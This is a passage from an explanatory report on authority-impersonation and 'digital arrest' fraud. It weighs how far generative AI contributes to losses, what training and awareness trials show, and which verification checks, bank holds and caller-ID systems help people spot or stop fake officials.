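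The largest average losses in the 2026 notice also came from scammers who posed as foreign police or diplomats to frighten foreign nationals, students and members of ethnic communities. These scams drew 1,809 complaints and took more than $140 million, an average of about $77,000. Some of the scammers wore fake uniforms and sat in mock government offices. The average loss to a false summons for jury duty or a missed court date was about $5,300. The notice doesn't separate the cases with uniforms and mock offices from the others, so some of the difference may come from the threat of extradition or the victims' wealth rather than the staging.

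Gold-courier scams send someone to collect the victim's gold in person, which doesn't require generative AI. IC3 received about 725 complaints of these scams in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, 44 times the losses in impersonation complaints that mentioned AI.

Japan is a good place to look for an effect from generative AI, because few criminals abroad speak Japanese well enough to pass as Japanese police officers. A gang that relied on AI for language would not need Japanese callers. In August 2025, Japanese police arrested 29 Japanese nationals whom Cambodia had sent home, on suspicion of phoning people in Japan while posing as police officers. This gang, at least, overcame the language barrier by recruiting native speakers.

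Police officers who handle these frauds tend to emphasise psychology. Kumar Ashish, an Indian police officer, wrote in The Pioneer in August 2026 that the criminal's greatest weapon is fear and "not technology". At a news conference reported in FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025*, the FBI agent Ronald Miller said call centres pose as officials to older people because most of that generation respect law enforcement.

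These arguments show that gangs can commit these frauds without AI, but not that AI hasn't increased them. A gang that already defrauds ten people a month with human callers might defraud fifteen with help from a chatbot. The sceptics' evidence also comes mostly from cases that police solved by arresting people. A gang that had replaced most of its callers with software would have fewer people to arrest, so its methods would appear in court records late or never.

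### Whether the effect is material

The number of frauds that involve AI doesn't show how much AI adds to losses, because many victims would have lost their money anyway. If frauds involving AI account for a share *s* of losses, and AI makes them *m* times as lucrative as they would otherwise have been, total losses without AI would be lower by *s* × (1 − 1/*m*). For example, if AI made these frauds 50% more lucrative, removing it would cut total losses by about 3% if it were involved in 10% of losses, and by about 17% if it were involved in half.

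For losses up to the end of 2025, the lower of these results seems closer to the truth. Few victims in the American data mention AI, Indian losses fell while the tools improved, and the known gangs had plenty of human callers. Generative AI has probably been a minor cause of the money lost to authority-impersonation fraud, and there is no good evidence yet that it has been a significant cause of digital-arrest losses. It already seems to matter for the small group of targets who know the official whose voice is being imitated.

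This judgement is weaker for 2026. The models have improved quickly, American complaints have kept rising at a rate nobody has explained, and the FBI has not yet published an AI tally for the year. If that tally shows that the share of impersonation complaints mentioning AI has risen from 0.8% to several per cent, that would be a reason to reconsider, particularly if the share has grown faster than in other frauds. A rise across all types of fraud could just mean that more people had learned to suspect AI.

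Better evidence would come from the criminals' side. Police who raid a compound could publish how many of the seized computers had AI tools on them and how workers used them, with separate figures for impersonating officials and for romance or investment fraud. Investigators could also test a random sample of recorded calls for synthetic speech, to replace victims' guesses with a measured rate. India's portal could ask complainants whether the call was on video and keep any recording they have, although callers often make victims delete it.

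## Do public campaigns and training make people refuse?

India has warned hundreds of millions of people about digital arrest, and complaints have since fallen, but it is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed. Trials in several countries show that a few minutes of training helps people recognise scams for days or weeks. There is hardly any evidence on whether campaigns or training reduce the money people lose.

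### What India and the United States have told people

In his radio address of 27 October 2024, Prime Minister Modi played a recording of a scam call and gave listeners three steps: stop, think and act. Acting meant calling the fraud helpline, 1930, and filing a complaint on the national portal. Around the end of that year, the government had phone companies play each subscriber a recorded warning several times a day before calls connected. Some versions warned about callers posing as police or judges, and others covered suspicious links and one-time passwords. People complained that the message delayed urgent calls, and the government cut it back in mid-2025.

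Complaints of digital arrest arrived almost as fast in early 2025 as in 2024 and fell steeply later that year, so the broadcast had no large immediate effect on them. The recorded message fits the timing of the fall better, but the authorities were also blocking SIM cards in those months.

Complaint counts are an awkward measure of whether a campaign reduces fraud, because the campaign can also change how many victims report. In 2008 Smith and Akman evaluated a month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand that used radio, television, 2,600 posters and 282,000 flyers. They concluded that it raised awareness and reporting, but they did little to measure whether fraud fell. Modi asked his listeners to complain, so his broadcast could have pushed complaints up even if fewer people were paying scammers.

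In August 2026 the Supreme Court ordered more campaigns, telling every State Legal Services Authority (the state bodies that provide free legal aid) to draw up awareness schemes on digital arrest immediately, SCC Online reported. The Court also asked for figures, by state and by bank, on money returned to victims, but not on what the awareness schemes achieved.

The main American campaign of 2026, "Never Ever", ran from 15 to 26 June and told people what government bodies and businesses will never do. The FTC, for example, says it will never demand money, make threats, tell people to transfer money or promise a prize. The FTC led the campaign with the Departments of Justice and Health and Human Services, and the partners included the American Bankers Association, Google and Microsoft.

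### One rule or a list of warning signs

To work, a warning may have to come to mind months later, while a scammer in uniform is threatening the listener with jail. A committee of the FTC Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group concluded in *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024) that strong emotion can stop people from recalling earlier warnings. It recommended messages with a few simple steps that people can picture themselves carrying out.

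Victims can apply the rule "no officer arrests anyone by video call" to what the caller has just done, without judging whether a warrant looks genuine. A list of warning signs is harder to use, because people have to remember the signs and decide whether any of them is present. It can also mislead them, since someone who has learned that forged papers contain spelling mistakes may trust a forgery that has none.

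Long lists of safety tips can also omit the relevant danger. In a trial in India, one group received a sheet of 17 tips based on a Reserve Bank of India booklet. The tips covered topics such as passwords, antivirus software and USB sticks, but none mentioned a caller who claims to be a police officer.

The rule about video calls has gaps too. A caller can avoid the word "arrest", use an ordinary phone call or cite a law that does not exist, as S. P. Oswal's callers did. A rule about money, such as "no official will ask you to move your savings to keep them safe", would cover more versions of the fraud. But it would help later in the call, when the victim may already be very frightened.

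The wording of warnings may matter as well. The FTC advisory group cites research in which older people who had repeatedly heard a false claim later remembered it as true, and it suggests stating what is true rather than repeating the false claim. India's message that there is no such thing as digital arrest repeats the fraudsters' phrase. Some people may remember only the phrase, though nobody seems to have tested this.

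People can also know a rule and not follow it. Writing in Generations, an American journal on ageing, the FTC educator Gema de las Heras describes a man she calls Harry, who knew not to ring numbers in unexpected emails. He rang one anyway, and people posing as officials threatened him with criminal charges. He told them his bank's name and part of his Social Security number before remembering that he didn't have the credit card in question.

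Many people also assume warnings are meant for somebody else. In a survey of 2,000 adults cited by the advisory group, 83% thought other people were more likely to be scammed than they were. More than half of the victims interviewed for *Mental States* had seen a warning from the payment platform while paying. Some took it for a general notice or a software fault, and about one victim in eight asked the scammer what it meant.

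The main trials did not compare a single rule with a list during a live call, so the case for one rule rests mostly on memory research.

### Recognising a scam in a test

In the 2021 experiment with an invented American agency, people who went along with the caller were slightly less aware of scams than those who doubted him. Their lower awareness may not be why they went along, so to find out whether training helps, researchers have to train some people at random and compare them with others.

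*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 experiment with 1,976 American adults. One group watched a three-minute video about the techniques of investment fraudsters, another read the same information, and a third got neither. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to invest in several offers, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating for the fraudulent offers was 5.41 in the untrained group, 3.21 after the video and 3.03 after the text.

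Six months later, people who had received the training once did no better than the untrained group. Those who also got a reminder after three months were still more wary of the fraudulent offers. They were nine percentage points more likely than untrained people to get all five questions right in a knowledge quiz, according to USC Schaeffer, a policy centre at the University of Southern California. Text alone may have backfired for people with little financial knowledge, who after six months thought the fraudulent offers less likely to lose them money.

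Robb and Wendel (2021) tested training on a case closer to authority-impersonation fraud in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*. They showed one group of Americans emails that appeared to come from the Social Security Administration, asked whether each was real, and then pointed out the clues. Other groups received written tips, the agency's own warnings or an unrelated text. Days later, the 712 people who completed the study judged whether 12 new messages were real.

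The interactive group got 8.9 right on average, compared with 8.1 for those who had read the unrelated text. The written tips and the agency's warnings made no significant difference. The benefit of the interactive training also faded:

- **After about 3.5 days**, trained people got 1.1 more messages right than untrained people.
- **After about 11.5 days**, they got 0.56 more right.
- **After four weeks**, in a separate test on a different email system, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

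The training also improved people's judgement of emails from Amazon and the Red Cross, but not of text messages. Much of it covered details such as sender addresses, which would not help someone on a video call.

The largest recent trial, *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025), divided 3,000 people in India into three groups. One played a 15-minute phone game that simulated scams and explained the tricks, including false claims of authority. Another watched awareness videos and read 17 safety tips, and the third played an unrelated game. The scam game moderately improved people's ability to spot scams, and the videos and tips helped less. The game's benefit was still present 21 days later, but the researchers planned to contact only the first two groups again, so the later result has no untrained group for comparison.

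Training can also improve one skill more than another. *Ability to Detect Digital Risks*, a 2025 study of older adults, found that the clearest gains from a course were in recognising misinformation.

Kubilay and colleagues, who studied brief scam education in Kenya, give good reasons to use such tests. Victims often misremember or hide fraud, and people who can't recognise scams may avoid useful services. But test-takers know that some of the messages are fake, whereas victims of digital arrest have no such hint and are also frightened.

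### Refusing a staged call

In a 2003 trial by the AARP Foundation, volunteers phoned 119 people whose names were on fraudsters' call lists seized by the FBI. They warned some about telephone fraud and asked the others about television. Within five days the researchers called everyone with a fraudulent sales pitch, and those who had been warned were significantly less likely to respond. People who had made their own plan for ending such a call did better. Telling people to picture a man in a black ski mask at the door did not help.

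Susanne Scheibe and colleagues ran a larger trial, published in 2014, with 895 people whom US postal inspectors had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers warned some about the scam the researchers would later stage and others about a different scam. A third group talked about television. Two or four weeks later, a caller offered to help each person apply for a federal grant and asked them to accept a package containing a bill for $279.

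Both warnings reduced outright acceptance, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's summary, *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*. The warning about the same scam also made more people refuse outright, but it worked only at two weeks. The warning about a different scam still worked at four weeks, though it mostly turned confident acceptance into sceptical acceptance. Scepticism without refusal is weak protection against digital arrest. Shweta Arya suspected a scam from the start, but she stayed on the line and lost her savings.

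Other evidence suggests that warnings wear off even faster. In a 2016 experiment led by Jan-Willem Bullée, callers told 48 employees that their computers were sending spam and asked them to install software. Of the 26 who had received no warning, 12 installed it. Only one of the 11 who had received a warning leaflet a week earlier did, compared with six of the 11 who had received it two weeks earlier. The groups are too small for the exact rates to be reliable, but the warning seems to have stopped working within two weeks.

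None of these callers threatened arrest, so it is unclear whether a warning that helps people turn down a grant or a sales pitch would also help them hang up on someone posing as a police officer.

### Losing less money

Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, measured real thefts. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a message through its online banking system, mainly to clients over 40. It warned about callers posing as the bank, the tax authority or the police. It told clients to hang up if a caller asked for their personal details or login code, and then ring the bank. The memory research recommends short, usable rules like this one.

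The researchers collected all 247 known cases in which clients had lost more than 1,000 kroner (about $150) in the six months before or after the message. In 149 of them, the fraudster had obtained the client's login details by phone. The researchers compared these victims with 1,200 other clients in two ways. One comparison measured how the fraud rate changed among clients who received the message and those who did not. The other compared clients just above and just below age 40 after the message.

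Neither comparison showed a significant effect, and the average loss did not change significantly. The message may still have helped. The bank did not know who had opened it, and the comparison around age 40 could easily have missed a modest benefit because it included only 37 victims.

The message may have been weaker because it came from the bank. One of the bank's fraud specialists said "there is something weird about the police or a bank promoting that message", since it tells people to distrust callers who claim to be the police or the bank.

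Studies like this are rare. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a 2026 review, describes psychological research on fraud, including research on which preventive programmes work, as "just emerging". Of the trials above, only the Danish one counted real victims and their losses.

Victims are too rare for small trials to reliably detect whether a campaign reduces fraud. Suppose one person in 4,400 falls victim each year and a campaign halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change within a year, researchers would need about 200,000 warned people and 200,000 unwarned people. They would expect about 47 victims in the unwarned group and 24 in the warned group.

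India's recorded message reached far more people than this, but phone companies introduced it across the country at about the same time. If they had introduced it state by state, officials could have compared losses in states with and without the message.

### Distrust of genuine officials

Training could protect people just by making them suspicious of everything, so that they also turn away genuine officials. Three of the trials tested for this by mixing genuine offers or messages with the false ones. The table covers the two American trials.

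| Training | Response to fakes, untrained → trained | Response to genuine items, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues, video | Interest in investing: 5.41 → 3.21 | Interest in investing: 5.14 → 4.80 |
| Burke and colleagues, text | Interest in investing: 5.41 → 3.03 | Interest in investing: 5.14 → 4.51 |
| Robb and Wendel, interactive | Mistaken for real: 2.24 → 1.81 of 7 | Mistaken for fake: 1.65 → 1.26 of 5 |
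| Robb and Wendel, written tips | Mistaken for real: 2.24 → 2.14 of 7 | Mistaken for fake: 1.65 → 1.76 of 5 |

In the investment trial, training also reduced interest in the genuine offer, by about a sixth to a quarter of the reduction for the fraudulent ones. The difference had disappeared after six months. Robb and Wendel's interactive training made people better at recognising both genuine messages and fakes, probably because they had practised on both. The changes from written tips were small enough to be due to chance.

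In the Indian trial, people were more suspicious of genuine cashback and shopping offers immediately after the scam game or the awareness videos, but this had worn off after 21 days. Roy and colleagues note that the Kenyan study also found more suspicion of genuine offers.

Some distrust comes from the scams themselves. One student told Zhang and colleagues that the number of scam messages made it tempting to report everything as junk, even though this meant losing real messages. A coordinator interviewed for *Engaging Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Research* thought fear of fraud was making older people reluctant to join genuine studies. Neither case involved training, so stopping the campaigns would not remove this kind of suspicion.

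None of these trials tested whether people became less willing to cooperate with real police officers. The harm probably depends on the rule people learn. Refusing an arrest by video call is harmless because no genuine officer makes one, but refusing to talk to any unknown caller who claims to be from the police could do harm. Officers phone witnesses and relatives, and sometimes people who are in the middle of being defrauded. To someone under digital arrest, that officer is another unknown caller, and the fraudsters have forbidden them to take such calls.

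## Can people check whether an official is real?

Someone who gets a call from a supposed police officer can usually find out whether it is genuine by hanging up, looking up the station's number and ringing it. Some governments, banks and phone companies run phone lines and websites where people can check a call or a document, and others label genuine calls and texts. Labels have greatly reduced fake texts in Singapore, but no study has shown that any of these checks reduces the money people lose to false officials.

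### When the caller supplies the check

In the 2021 experiment with an invented American agency, 12 of the 17 people who rang the number in its letters and emails went along with the agent, compared with about half of those the agent rang. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that people who ring in are more vulnerable. With only 17 callers, the gap could be due to chance, and anyone who found the letter suspicious had little reason to ring. But ringing the number gave no protection, because it led back to the people who had sent the letter. The website named in the letter also belonged to them, and it recorded 246 visits.

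Indian fraudsters imitated the Supreme Court's website, so a victim who looked for confirmation on the fake site could have found a forged order there. The Court's registry reported the site to the CBI, according to Sharma's *CBI Launches Nationwide Crackdown On Digital Arrest Scam Network* (2026).

A check works only if the number or address comes from somewhere other than the caller, such as a bank card, an old letter or a search the person makes without the caller's help. Comparing the number on the screen with the one on the police website is not enough, because a spoofed call can display the station's real number. Ringing that number back is a much better test, because spoofing doesn't change where a new call goes and the person normally reaches the real station. On WhatsApp, however, ringing back reaches the fraudster again.

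### Numbers to call

In the UK, people who get a suspicious call about their bank account can hang up and dial 159. They choose their bank from a recorded menu and are connected to its genuine customer line. MoneyWeek's *159* explains that Stop Scams UK, a group of banks, technology firms and phone companies, set up the number to interrupt frauds in which the caller poses as the victim's bank. Three digits are easy to remember, so people do not have to search for a number while they are frightened.

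The line connected more than 400,000 calls in 2025–26, and daily volume rose by 29%, according to Stop Scams UK's *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* (2026). The group calculates that the line would have saved £4.5 million if 1% of calls, an assumed share, each prevented a loss of £1,000. The same document gives an average loss of £8,800 for bank impersonation. At that average, preventing one theft in every 880 calls would save the same amount. Nobody has published a follow-up of callers to find out how many had been about to pay.

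The 159 number covers only banks, and Ofcom's *What to do about a scam call, text or message* tells people to use it if their bank supports it. Someone whose caller claims to be a detective can't use it to reach the police, but if the caller wants money moved, the bank's staff may still recognise the fraud.

Several Asian helplines cover every kind of scam, including the Hong Kong police's 24-hour line (18222), Taiwan's 165 line and Singapore's ScamShield helpline (1799). Operators listen to the caller's story and judge whether it sounds like a scam. This suits authority-impersonation fraud well, because an operator can recognise a phrase such as "safe account" as a sign of a scam without tracing the supposed officer. India's 1930 helpline mainly takes reports from people who have already lost money, but also accepts reports of attempted scams.

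These hotlines help only people who believe the operator can tell whether an official is real, and Hong Kong victims of supposed mainland officers may doubt that. Singapore avoids some confusion by advertising one short number, but agencies there also give out their own numbers. The Law Ministry, for example, tells people to check through its hotline or an online form, according to Asia News Network's *At least US$6.6 million lost in Singapore since February to scammers*.

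### Checking a notice online

India's Enforcement Directorate (ED) has a way to check its summonses, which order a person to appear or produce documents. Officers generate each summons on the ED's computer system, which prints a QR code and a passcode on it. The Enforcement Directorate's *Procedure for verification of summons* gives two ways to check one:

- **By code.** The recipient scans the QR code, which opens a page on the ED's website, and types in the passcode.
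- **By number.** The recipient goes to the ED's website, chooses "Verify Your Summons" and enters the summons number and the passcode.

If the details match, the screen shows the name of the person summoned, the officer's name and rank, and the date. The recipient can then compare these with the paper.

Typing in the ED's official address is safer than scanning a QR code on the document, because a forger could print a code that opens a copy of the ED's site.

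The system can't confirm a summons until 24 hours after the ED issues it, excluding weekends and public holidays, so one issued at noon on a Friday can't be checked until noon on Monday. Until then, a genuine summons and a forged one both fail the check. S. P. Oswal lost his money in two days, and the Faridabad couple lost theirs in three. Officers may also issue a summons outside the system in "exceptional circumstances", and the recipient then has to ring or email a named ED official. A fraudster can use both gaps to explain why his papers don't appear on the website.

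Many forgeries are not summonses. The Ambala couple could not have used this check on any of the forged orders the Supreme Court of India listed in their case.

The ED announced its check in 2021, three years before digital-arrest complaints peaked (Enforcement Directorate, 2021). It announced the check again in 2025, a few weeks after the Ambala fraud, and still warned that people found it hard to tell a fake summons from a real one (Enforcement Directorate, 2025). The growth in complaints does not prove that the check fails those who use it, and the ED has not published how many people do.

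The CBI introduced its own service, ABHAY, in spring 2026. According to the Free Press Journal's *CBI Launches 'ABHAY' AI-Powered Notice Verification System To Combat Digital Arrest Scams*, the user opens the CBI's website, clicks on the ABHAY logo, confirms a mobile number with a one-time password and uploads a scan of the notice. A chatbot then classifies the notice as genuine or potentially fraudulent. The user doesn't have to wait a day, and a relative or bank clerk with a photograph of the notice could presumably check it for the victim.

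ABHAY works only for CBI notices, as The Tech Outlook points out. Digital-arrest callers often pose as several agencies in one call, so a victim might need the CBI's chatbot for one document, the ED's website for another and the Supreme Court's website for a third. A single service for all agencies would be easier to remember. A "not found" result would prove a notice fake only if every agency entered every notice in the service before sending it.

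### Registered sender names in Singapore

Texts can show a name in place of a phone number, and for years almost anyone could choose the name. Phones group messages by sender name, so a fake text sent under a bank's name appeared below the bank's real ones. Around December 2021, about 790 customers of the Singapore bank OCBC lost S$13.7 million to such texts.

Singapore has a registry of SMS sender names, and phone companies block texts that use a registered name without permission. The country's telecoms regulator, IMDA, piloted the registry in August 2021 and set up the full version in March 2022 (IMDA, 2022). Joining was voluntary until 31 January 2023. From then on, according to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023), any organisation that used a sender name had to register it, and texts from unregistered names arrived with the label "Likely-SCAM". Since July 2024 all government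 agencies have sent their texts under one name, gov.sg.

| Measure | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary registry, March 2022 | Text scams fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022 | Commsrisk |
| Compulsory registry, January 2023 | Text scam cases fell 70% in three months | IMDA |
| Blocks on calls from abroad that show a Singapore number, December 2022 | Such calls fell from about 700 million to 18 million between the first nine months of 2022 and of 2023 | IMDA |
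| Single name for government texts, July 2024 | 391 million texts sent, none of them a scam, and 84% of the public recognise the name | MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry |

The registry almost certainly caused much of the fall in fake texts, but the 64% overstates its effect because the comparison starts in the quarter of the OCBC thefts, when text scams were unusually common. Texts were a minor route for scams even then, accounting for about 10% of scam reports in 2021 and 8% in the second quarter of 2022, according to Commsrisk.

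Scams by fake officials increased in Singapore even after government texts had become trustworthy. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* records 3,363 cases in 2025, up from 1,504 in 2024. Losses rose 60% to S$242.9 million (about $190 million). The scammers mostly used phone calls and WhatsApp rather than texts.

Scammers also reuse the sender names that agencies gave up when they moved to gov.sg. The Online Citizen's *Public warned of LTA and Royal Malaysia Police phishing scams targeting travellers* (2026) describes texts about unpaid tolls sent under the Land Transport Authority's old sender name. Singapore's rules bind only its own phone companies, which may be why these scammers targeted people travelling to Malaysia.

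### One number for the police

Until November 2026, genuine calls from Singapore's police came from many landlines and mobile phones, so the public could not tell them from fake ones. *Police calls will soon come from a new 6000-0999 number* (Chee, 2026) reports that every police call has come from 6000-0999 since 2 November. Nobody else in Singapore can use the number, and phone companies block calls from abroad that display it. A text from gov.sg follows each call, even an unanswered one, and usually names the officer. If the officer wants a call back, the text gives the number to call.

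The text matters because it arrives by a different route from the call. To fake both, a fraudster would have to get past the protections on the phone number and the sender name. A missing text is a reason to doubt the call, but only for people who know to expect one.

It is too early to measure the effect. Before the launch, cases of people posing as police officers had already risen to at least 1,310 in the first nine months of 2026, from 1,010 a year earlier, while losses had fallen from S$61.4 million to S$53.3 million. Other agencies will get similar numbers later, so officials could compare impersonation of the police with impersonation of agencies that have yet to change. But scammers may switch to posing as those agencies, which would make the police number look more effective than it is.

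Scammers have already adapted to the block on spoofed calls from abroad. Since May 2026 some have called from unfamiliar eight-digit numbers starting with 3, a range that Singapore uses for internet telephony, which lets them use a real local number instead of faking one. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Government Officials Impersonation Scams Involving Telephone Numbers* (2026) reports at least 12 cases by July, with losses of about S$274,000.

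Banks in Singapore use a check that is harder to get around. When a bank calls a customer, its app sends a notification at the start of the call, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The customer already has the app, and a scammer posing as the bank can't send notifications through it. A government app could do the same for calls from the police.

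### Caller labels in India and the United States

India has reserved numbers starting with 160 for routine service calls from government bodies and regulated financial firms. A customer who gets a call about a bank account can check the first digits, much as Singaporeans now can with police calls. But investigating officers often ring from ordinary mobile phones, so an ordinary number doesn't show that an "inspector" is fake.

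India has also decided to have phones display the caller's name. The name comes from the details the subscriber gave the phone company when buying the SIM card, so the caller can't type in "CBI Mumbai". When the call reaches the recipient's network, the system looks up the name and shows it with the number. A gang using a SIM card bought in someone else's name would show up as an unknown private person. That should look odd to anyone expecting an officer, though a real officer calling from a private phone would look just as odd.

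The United States relies on signed caller ID, a system known as STIR/SHAKEN, which large phone companies had to adopt by the end of June 2021. The company where the call starts attaches a digital signature that grades how much it knows:

- **A** means that it knows the customer and knows the customer may use the number shown.
- **B** means that it knows the customer but not whether the number is theirs.
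- **C** means only that the call entered its network at a certain point.

The company that delivers the call checks the signature and may show the recipient a tick or a word such as "verified".

The signature confirms only that the caller has a right to use the phone number. A fraudster who legitimately rents a number can get the top grade and then claim to be from the tax office. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, has found valid signatures on many automated nuisance calls. Older parts of the phone network also can't carry signatures, so many calls lose theirs on the way. TransNexus estimated in 2024 that only about four in ten calls arrived with one. In a 2022 report to Congress, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, likewise treated the older networks as the main gap.

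The system makes it easier for investigators to trace where a bad call entered the network. It has not visibly cut impersonation losses, since both the FTC and the FBI recorded more money lost by Americans to government impersonators in 2025 than in 2024. Losses might have grown faster without it, but there is no comparison group to test this.

### Victims who cannot make the check

Scammers defeat most of these checks by keeping the victim on the line and forbidding outside contact, so knowing the right number is little help to someone under digital arrest.

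Hanging up may not be enough on a landline. Which?'s *Top 10 scam calls plaguing the UK* advises people to use a different phone or wait at least 15 minutes before ringing a trusted number, because the scammer may be able to hold the line open so that the same gang answers when the victim dials the bank or the police.

Gangs in South Korea have done something similar with mobile phones. The caller persuades the victim to install an app, supposedly to view a case file or protect an account. When the victim later dials the police, a bank or the financial regulator, the app connects the call to the gang while the screen shows the genuine number. In 2022 the security company Kaspersky described an app of this kind aimed at Koreans. A victim who follows the advice to find the number independently and dial it therefore still reaches the fraudster. Checking from somebody else's phone avoids the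 problem.

Outsiders, such as the daughter who helped the Ambala couple, are better placed to make the check because the caller is not controlling their phones or frightening them. Hotlines and notice checkers might do more good if campaigns also addressed relatives, neighbours and bank clerks, who could use them on a victim's behalf.

Calls on WhatsApp and similar apps don't carry the network's labels, because they travel over the internet, outside the systems that verify names and signatures. In the case before the Delhi High Court, the prosecution says the first call came over WhatsApp from an Indian mobile number, and that the caller then added others, including a supposed CBI officer. An app may show a profile name and picture, but users choose these themselves.

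All calls from Singapore's police now come from one new number, which they will not use on WhatsApp or Telegram, so residents can treat any WhatsApp call from "the police" as fake. India has no equivalent rule for every police force. Such a rule would cost little and would cover WhatsApp, the app that appears most often in the cases.

### What agencies could promise never to do

If an agency promises that its officers will never do a certain thing, people can identify an impostor without contacting anyone, because only an impostor would do it. This works only if every genuine officer keeps the promise and it rules out something the fraudster needs to do.

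IMDA makes the simplest promise, telling the public that its officers "will never call you". A regulator can keep that promise, but police have to reach witnesses and relatives. Singapore's police want people to recognise and answer their calls, so a blanket rule against answering would undermine the new number.

The more things a government promises its officials will never do, the harder the promise is to keep. A banner on the website that carries IMDA's *SMS Performance Measurement for 2025* says that officials will never call to ask people to transfer money, verify refunds, disclose bank details or give personal information. Officials can keep the part about money, but probably not the part about personal information, because a real officer who phones a witness will want to confirm who has answered. People who know the rule and get such a call may decide either that the real officer is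 an impostor or that the rule has exceptions.

Singapore's officials also say that they never transfer calls to other government agencies, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lose S$2.9mil in less than three weeks* (2026). But in 94% of official-impersonation cases there in the first half of 2026, callers posed both as staff of banks, phone companies or other financial firms and as local officials, typically transferring the victim from one to the other. Taken literally, the promise doesn't cover this transfer, because the caller who makes it claims to work for a private company. To cover it, banks and phone companies would have to promise that they never connect customers to the police.

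Open Magazine's *Supreme Court Cracks Down on 'Digital Arrest' Scams* reports that India's Home Ministry has ruled out both investigations and arrests by video call. This covers the central step in a digital arrest, but it needs careful wording because Indian courts do hold hearings by video and the criminal code allows courts to serve some summonses electronically. A promise that "no court will ever contact you online" would be false, and a fraudster could point that out. "No officer or court will ask you to move money while a case is open" would be safer, but real courts do order deposits and fines, so the promise would have to add that such orders go through a lawyer or a court office, never through a caller.

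American agencies have the same problem. The tax office usually makes first contact by post, and the Social Security Administration phones people in some circumstances, so neither can truthfully promise never to call. They could promise to send a letter before calling, but letters are also easy to forge, as the 2021 experiment showed.

### Cloned voices and faces

Voice clones hardly affect checks that depend on who controls a phone number. A person who dials 159 reaches the bank whether the original caller was a human, a recording or a machine. Singapore's police number and its follow-up text don't depend on the officer's voice. The ED's website compares a summons with the agency's own record, so the quality of a forgery makes no difference.

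Clones make recognising someone a less reliable check, as the cases of the false Italian defence minister and the false Ukrainian foreign minister suggest. In both cases, calling the minister's office on a number the target already had would have been a better test than judging the caller's voice or appearance. Generative AI has also made a badge or uniform on video, which was already weak evidence, even weaker.

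ABHAY may be more vulnerable to forged notices than the ED's check, depending on how it works. If the chatbot looks up each notice in the CBI's records, better forgeries make no difference. But if it judges a notice by its layout, stamps and wording, forgeries made with image models could pass because they lack the usual mistakes. A false confirmation from the CBI's own website would be more convincing than the fraudster's assurances.

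AI could also make the rerouting apps cheaper to run. When a victim calls the police or a bank, the gang needs someone to answer, at any hour, who sounds like they work there. A synthetic voice could take all of those calls.

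## Can banks, phone companies and police stop the fraud?

Banks and phone companies can interrupt a digital arrest without convincing the victim that the caller is lying. A bank can hold a payment, and a phone network can refuse to connect a call that shows a false number. The evidence that these measures block individual steps of the fraud is stronger than the evidence that they reduce total losses, because gangs often switch to another way of collecting money or impersonate a different agency.

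### What an outsider can see

Banking experience does not always protect a frightened person from fraud. Rediff's *Digital arrest case* (2026) reports that Naresh Malhotra, a 78-year-old retired banker, lost ₹22.92 crore (about $2.5 million) after nearly a month under digital arrest. He has asked the Supreme Court to make the banks involved deposit the whole sum.

Nobody was threatening his banks' staff, and they could see things he couldn't. A victim sees only the details of a supposed government account, but the bank that holds it may see that the account is a few weeks old, that several strangers have paid large sums into it, and that the money leaves within minutes.

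Some callers anticipate the bank's checks, so they stay on a video call while the victim is at the counter or take control of the phone that the bank rings to confirm transfers. A check that relies on the customer's answers can therefore fail even when the bank carries it out properly.

### Branch staff

The most encouraging results come from BankSafe, AARP's course on financial exploitation for bank and credit-union staff. In a 2019 evaluation, researchers at Virginia Tech followed nearly 2,000 front-line workers at 82 institutions for six months. Workers who had taken the course reported about four times as many suspected cases as those who had not, and saved 16 times as much money.

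The 16-fold difference is probably the less reliable result, since one customer with a large balance can make up much of the money saved. The study also relied on workers' own reports, and a course that teaches people to report suspicions would increase reports even if it stopped few thefts. The cases covered all kinds of exploitation, including theft by relatives.

British bank staff can call the police to a branch under the Banking Protocol, which the banks credit with stopping tens of millions of pounds of fraud a year. A real officer may be especially useful against a scammer posing as police, because the victim can compare the two. But branch staff can't help someone who makes every transfer from a phone at home, and honest customers have to explain to staff why they want their own money.

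### Delaying the payment

The victim's bank can hold a payment before it leaves, or the payment system can credit the recipient later, which Indian officials call "lagged credit". A debit hold stops a mule account from passing on money that has already arrived.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, had drafted a debit-hold procedure by February 2026. That month the Supreme Court of India recorded that about 26 of 53 banks were using Mule Hunter AI, software that looks for mule accounts. In August the court ordered the RBI to issue the procedure within four weeks and to introduce delayed payments, SCC Online reported.

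Holding suspicious payments also delays honest customers, because nearly all large transfers are genuine. Suppose a bank handles a million large transfers a month, of which 100 go to fraudsters. If its software catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones, it will hold about 10,000 honest payments, or 125 for every theft it catches. If information about the receiving account cuts the share wrongly flagged to 0.1%, the bank will hold about 12 honest payments for every theft it catches. The real rates are not public. Roy reports in *Supreme Court to vet RBI's digital fraud regulations before notification* that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked in October 2026 for data on how many suspicious payments banks had blocked and how many they had missed.

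A delay may also not help if the victim is still obeying the callers when it ends. A 24-hour hold would not by itself have saved the Ambala couple, who obeyed their callers for two weeks. It helps if the bank uses the time to reach a relative or the police, or if a daily limit keeps the victim from sending everything before someone intervenes.

Singapore has gone further than most countries. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who insists on paying a scammer, for 30 days at a time. This is a serious power because it overrides an adult's decision about their own money, and the police describe it as a last resort. It is one of the few measures aimed directly at victims who believe the scammer over the police.

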